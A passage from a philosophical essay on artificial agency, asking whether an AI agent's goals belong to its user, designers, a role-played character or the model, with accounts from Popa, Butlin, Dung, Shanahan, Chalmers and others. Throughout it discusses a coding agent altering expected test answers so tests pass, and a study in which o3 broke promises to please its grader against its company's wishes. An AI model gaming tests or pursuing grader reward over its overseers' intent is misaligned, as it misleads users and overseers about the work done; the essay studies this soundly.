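Finally, a chatbot acts only by writing. If a man says he has no money and then pays for dinner, we judge by what he did. If a chatbot contradicts something it wrote earlier, we have two statements and no other action to help us choose between them. An agent that uses tools provides more evidence. If the coding agent writes that the expected answers are correct and then changes them, we have some reason to doubt that it was trying to get the program right, though it may have changed its mind or made a mistake.

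One remedy is to train a belief into a model, as Højmark and colleagues did. Smith and colleagues warn that this doesn't always work, particularly if the belief is implausible, and that we have to check whether the model holds it, as we would with any other belief. This was easier to check in the models that Højmark and colleagues had trained to please a particular party, because their goals were fairly well known. When these models' behaviour changed in the expected direction, it was reasonable to conclude that their beliefs had changed.

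## Whose goals an artificial agent pursues

Suppose we have good evidence that the coding agent changed the expected answers in order to make the tests pass. The programmer asked for passing tests, so the goal seems to be hers. But her request had this effect only because developers had trained the model to follow instructions, so perhaps the goal is theirs. It could also belong to the model, or to the helpful assistant the model is playing.

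We can test each answer by looking at where the goal came from or by changing the agent's situation:

| If the goal belongs to | We should find that |
|---|---|
| The user | The agent drops it when she gives a different instruction |
| The designers | The agent has it because they intended it to, and they would count failure to achieve it as a fault |
| A character | It disappears when the same model plays a different character |
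| The model | It remains when the instruction and the character change, even if the designers never wanted it |

There can be more than one right answer to whose goals an artificial agent pursues, because where a goal came from is a separate question from who or what has it now. A clerk may file tax returns only because his employer told him to, but filing them is still what he is trying to do.

### Goals that people set

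Popa (2021), in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, argues that an AI system's goals belong to the people who made it:

1. An artificial agent must act according to goals or norms. Running without supervision is not enough.
2. People set an AI system's goals through research, design and training. The system may set sub-goals, but only as means to the goals that people gave it.
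3. So the system can have a minimal kind of agency, but the goals it follows are not its own.
4. Because people set the goals, only people are morally responsible for what the system does.

Popa's example is software that learns to monitor a patient's mental health. When the information is ambiguous, the software may overestimate the patient's risk of self-harm and advise him accordingly. Popa thinks this caution makes sense because the designers wanted to encourage people to seek help, and that the workings of the software alone can't explain it. If the software fails, responsibility may lie with the designers and programmers, and perhaps with the medical staff who thought it suitable for this patient.

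Popa discusses a 2004 account of artificial agency by Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders that doesn't mention goals. It requires an agent to interact with its surroundings, operate without outside influence and learn from its interactions. The monitoring software would meet these conditions equally well if a company had designed it to keep patients using the app, however ill they became. Popa objects that the account leaves out goals, which we need to know to judge what the software does.

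Popa prefers the account of Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues (2009), in which a minimal agent is distinct from its environment, acts in it by itself, and does so according to a goal or norm. She then asks who sets the norm. Animals have the goals of survival and reproduction, even if they can't represent them, whereas an AI system's goals come from problems that people want to solve.

Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio (2019) divide agency among designers, users and the AI system. In their view, the system has causal agency, but only people have intentional agency. If the software's warning leads a patient to phone a helpline, the software helps cause the call but doesn't intend anything. Popa agrees that responsibility always lies with people, though she is more willing to say that the software acts and follows a goal.

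Popa's third step doesn't follow from her second. People bred and trained sheepdogs to herd sheep, but a sheepdog circling a flock is pursuing a goal of its own. Popa could reply that a dog, unlike software, also has goals that serve its own survival. But a dog with those goals can also have the goal of herding. Dennett made a similar point about derived intentionality with his example of a robot that had to survive for four centuries.

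### A goal that nobody chose

Popa's second step is partly an empirical claim, and the 2026 study of OpenAI's o3 by Højmark and colleagues counts against it. Late in training, the model usually kept or broke its promise depending on which it believed the grader rewarded, even when it believed the company's leadership wanted the opposite. OpenAI built the grader, but presumably nobody there wanted a model that would pursue the grader's rewards against the company's wishes.

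This model favoured the grader even when it believed that the leadership wanted something else. Popa therefore could not easily call pleasing the grader a sub-goal, because a sub-goal is a means to what the designers want.

She could also call it a design fault. In one of her examples, a toy robot learns to run around a flat and injures a child. Running around was part of its purpose, which was to entertain the child, but it violated a further norm, safety. OpenAI's model likewise fell short of what its designers wanted. This may be the right assessment of the training, but it doesn't explain the model's behaviour. To predict when the model will break its promise, we need to know what it believes the grader rewards, and we can't reliably infer that from what the designers wanted.

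This also weakens an advantage that Popa claims for her approach. She points out that people can understand a system's purpose even when they can't follow its calculations, if the designers are open about it. But if training can produce a goal that the designers did not choose, people won't find it in the design documents.

The agent's goal has a human origin, since people chose the tasks and rewards, but it can still be the agent's own. Similarly, a child's fear of dogs is the child's own even if the parents caused it without meaning to.

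### How learning can produce a goal

Butlin (2022) explains in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Croatian Journal of Philosophy) how a system can acquire a goal through learning. We have hearts because earlier hearts pumped blood, so pumping blood is the heart's function, and a heart can do it well or badly. Learning, like natural selection, preserves features that have had the right effects, so it can also give them functions. But a heart has no goals, so having a goal must require more than having a function.

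Butlin compares two programs. AlexNet, from 2012, labels pictures. In training, it assigned a label to each picture, received the correct one and adjusted its weights. Its answer had no effect on which picture came next. Butlin says that AlexNet has the function of labelling pictures but no goal. The other program, DQN, learned to play Atari video games from the screen and the score, without being given the correct moves. Its moves affected what appeared on the screen next, so a move that scored nothing could lead to a position where it scored a lot.

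DQN keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s. After each action it adjusts the estimate in the direction of an error:

error = R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here R is the reward it has just received, s′ is the new state and a′ is the best action available there. The number γ, usually a little less than 1, gives later rewards less weight.

Suppose a player can take a coin worth 1 point, which ends the game, or pick up a key, which is worth nothing but opens a door worth 10 points. Let γ be 0.9, let every estimate start at 0, and suppose that the program corrects each error in full:

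1. The first time it picks up the key, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0, so its estimate for the key stays at 0.
2. It then opens the door and the game ends. The error is 10 + 0 − 0 = 10, so its estimate for the door rises to 10.
3. The next time it picks up the key, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, so its estimate for the key rises to 9.

The program's reward estimate for picking up the key is now higher than any reward the coin could bring. The program picks up the key because of what this lets it do afterwards. Butlin counts a system as an agent if it has learned to produce its outputs through a process sensitive to such later benefits. Its goal is then to get more reward over the whole episode.

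On Butlin's account, a program trained only to copy DQN's moves would therefore not be an agent, even if it played equally well. Dennett would presumably disagree, since the two programs are equally predictable from the intentional stance. A language model trained only to predict text is not an agent on Butlin's account either, because its predictions don't affect the text it receives next in training. But developers also train coding agents by rewarding them for completing multi-step tasks, in which each command affects what the agent reads next. These agents seem to meet Butlin's condition.

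On Butlin's account, a system's goal depends on what its training rewarded, which may not be what its designers hoped to reward. But past rewards can be a poor guide to what a system is now pursuing. The CoinRun agent was rewarded for getting coins, so on this account it failed when it missed the coin and ran to the end of the level. Researchers still had to move the coin to find out what the agent was pursuing, because its past rewards didn't settle that question.

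### Degrees of agency

Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, doesn't look for one condition that separates agents from everything else. His account has five dimensions:

- **Goal-directedness:** how far the system seeks out certain states and maintains them when something interferes. At a higher level, it chooses actions by calculating the value of their outcomes.
- **Autonomy:** whether it starts acting without a prompt, and how much it relies on what it has learned.
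- **Efficacy:** how far it can affect the world without someone else's help.
- **Planning:** how far ahead it can make decisions that depend on one another.
- **Intentionality:** whether it can act for reasons, which Dung connects with having beliefs and being able to reflect on its reasons.

One system is more of an agent than another overall only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. We can't always rank two systems this way. For example, a cat starts its own activities, while a coding agent waits for a prompt but may plan further ahead.

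Dung and Popa treat unintended goals very differently. Dung says that a highly autonomous system can develop new goals that its designer did not intentionally give it, as cats acquire new preferences during their lives. So if o3 came to pursue the grader's approval without anyone intending it, that would count towards its being an agent on his account.

A goal can also be a system's own in a stricter sense. Dung suggests that a system may own its reasons if it can recognise them as reasons and approve or reject them. When o3 wrote that it would break its promise because of how its work was usually graded, it stated a reason, but this doesn't show that it could have rejected that reason. Researchers could show a model evidence that it favours the grader, ask whether it endorses this, and check whether its answer affects what it does next.

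### The model and its characters

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) deny in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* that a language model has goals of its own. Developers start a conversation with a hidden description of a helpful assistant, and the model continues the text as that character would. But its training text contains many other characters, including rejected lovers and AI systems that attack people to protect themselves, and a user can lead the model into playing one of these. The paper describes the model as "role-play all the way down", so if it threatens the user, the threat doesn't reveal a goal the model had all along.

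The model may not even have settled on one character. Suppose a user asks it to think of an object and then tries to guess the object in up to twenty questions. When he gives up, the model names something that fits all its answers. If he regenerates that reply, the model will sometimes name a different object that also fits, so it can't have chosen one at the start. Shanahan and colleagues note that a model could avoid this by writing its choice down where the user can't see it, as models that reason before answering can now do.

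The programmer could adapt this test to her agent by saving the session before the agent edits anything, then running it many times from that point. If the agent always finds some way to get the tests to pass, its goal was probably already fixed, even if its methods vary. If it sometimes pursues a quite different goal, it had probably not yet settled on either one.

Shanahan and colleagues were writing about models that had learned only to predict text. Later training with rewards could give a model a goal that affects how it plays every character. They also admit that once a model can send emails, it matters less whether the model is acting for itself or playing a character who does.

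Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, compare conversations with language models to a game of Dungeons and Dragons. Roberta plays the Ruthless Queen and Callum plays Cadenza the Bard. Callum can predict what the Queen will do from her wish to keep order at court. But he can predict it just as well by supposing that Roberta wants to have a good time and believes that the Queen likes order. This also explains what happens when someone steps out of character to argue about the rules. Callum therefore doesn't need to suppose that the Queen has a mind in addition to Roberta's.

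Keeling and Street think the opposite is true of a language model. They cite a finding by Marks and colleagues (2026) that, outside conversations between a user and an assistant, even models with further training behave much like models trained only to predict text. Keeling and Street conclude that the character has no player behind it whose wishes would explain its behavior. If having a mind consists in being best explained by mental states, then the character has a mind, though Keeling and Street don't try to prove that premise.

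They also distinguish such a character from Wilson, the volleyball that a castaway befriends in the film *Cast Away*. Two castaways would have no reason to agree about what Wilson will do next, whereas two users can predict a character's reply and see who was right.

We can use their reasoning to look for a player behind the characters. If a model pursued the same goal while playing many different characters, we could predict its behaviour better by ascribing that goal to the model than by ascribing it to each character separately.

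### What has the goal during a conversation

Jonathan Birch, whom Keeling and Street are answering, objects that nothing persists through a conversation that could have a goal, since one reply may come from a data centre in Vancouver and the next from one in Virginia. Chalmers thinks something does persist. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), he says we talk to a virtual entity tied to the conversation, which he calls a thread. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes Chalmers's definition of a thread as a series of running copies of a model, each of which receives the conversation so far from the one before. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* repeats Chalmers's comparison with an Amazon shopping cart, which remains the same cart even though several machines store it.

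Chalmers ascribes only "quasi-desires" to this entity. Something has a quasi-desire if we can interpret it, from its behaviour, as having a desire, whether or not it really has one. He accepts that even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has a quasi-desire to cover the flat.

Congdon objects that a single prompt can reverse these quasi-desires. If a user tells the model to act as a villain, the same thread continues but seems to want the opposite of what it wanted before. This shows that a thread and a character are different things, since one thread can contain several characters. The same character can also appear in thousands of threads. The reversal doesn't show that the earlier quasi-desire was absent, since people also change their minds.

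Chalmers's answer also doesn't explain why a thread has its goal. If the coding agent changes expected answers in one session because of something the programmer wrote there, the explanation is in the thread. But we should look for the explanation in the model's training if the agent keeps doing this in new sessions with different programmers.

### Whether a goal outlasts a character

To find out whether a goal belongs to the model, researchers could give the model tasks in which that goal conflicts with what the user wants and with what the character would want. For example, they could repeat the promise test with the model playing a scrupulous accountant, a lazy contractor and a villain who hates being graded. They would have to start new conversations and vary the wording, since models' stated preferences often change with the phrasing of the question.

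Behaviour that persists across every character a model plays would not be enough to show that the model itself has a goal, because a model might use the same favourite phrase in every role without having any goal in doing so. Researchers would also have to reverse the model's beliefs about what the grader rewards and see whether its behaviour changes to match. If the model adjusted to suit the grader whether it was playing an accountant, a contractor or a villain, it would be hard to explain this by what each character wants. If it did so only when playing the helpful assistant, the goal would seem to belong to that character.

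The result could still be ambiguous. Developers train models to play the assistant by default, and traces of the assistant may remain when the model plays another character. A goal that persists across characters might therefore belong to the model itself or to the assistant, which the model is still partly playing. The distinction makes little difference to someone deciding whether to use the model, because she can't remove the goal by changing the prompt in either case.

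### The responsibility gap

In 2004 Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines would create a "responsibility gap". As Popa presents the argument, programmers become creators of "software organisms" whose exact code they don't know and can't check for errors. Such a machine's behavior depends more on its surroundings than on how it started out, and nobody can control each of its operations. If people are responsible only for what they can control, there may be nobody responsible for some of the harm the machine does.

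Popa replies that the gap appears only if we look at the machine's operations and ignore what people built it to do. Suppose the mental-health software concludes that a patient is better and stops giving advice, and he falls ill again. Nobody chose that conclusion, but the software has failed at the task its designers gave it, so they need to improve its programming or training. Several people may share the responsibility, and here Popa borrows Collingwood's point that different people can correctly name different causes of the same car accident.

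This shows that it is usually someone's job to put things right. But there may not always be someone to blame, since Popa agrees with Matthias that people should not be blamed for what they could not fully control. Popa also holds people responsible because they set the goals, so her reply is weakest for goals like the one in the o3 study.

Developers can be responsible for a goal that belongs to the model, if they could have foreseen that their training might produce it and could have tested for it. Similarly, a man who lets an aggressive dog run loose is responsible if it bites someone, because he knew the danger and could have kept the dog on a lead. He is responsible even though he never wanted it to bite and the dog may have had its own reasons. In the early days of a training method, developers may have had no way of knowing what goals it could produce. Researchers have since published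 evidence that models can learn to put satisfying the grader ahead of doing the intended task, so a developer who rewards passing tests without checking how the model passes them now has much less of an excuse.
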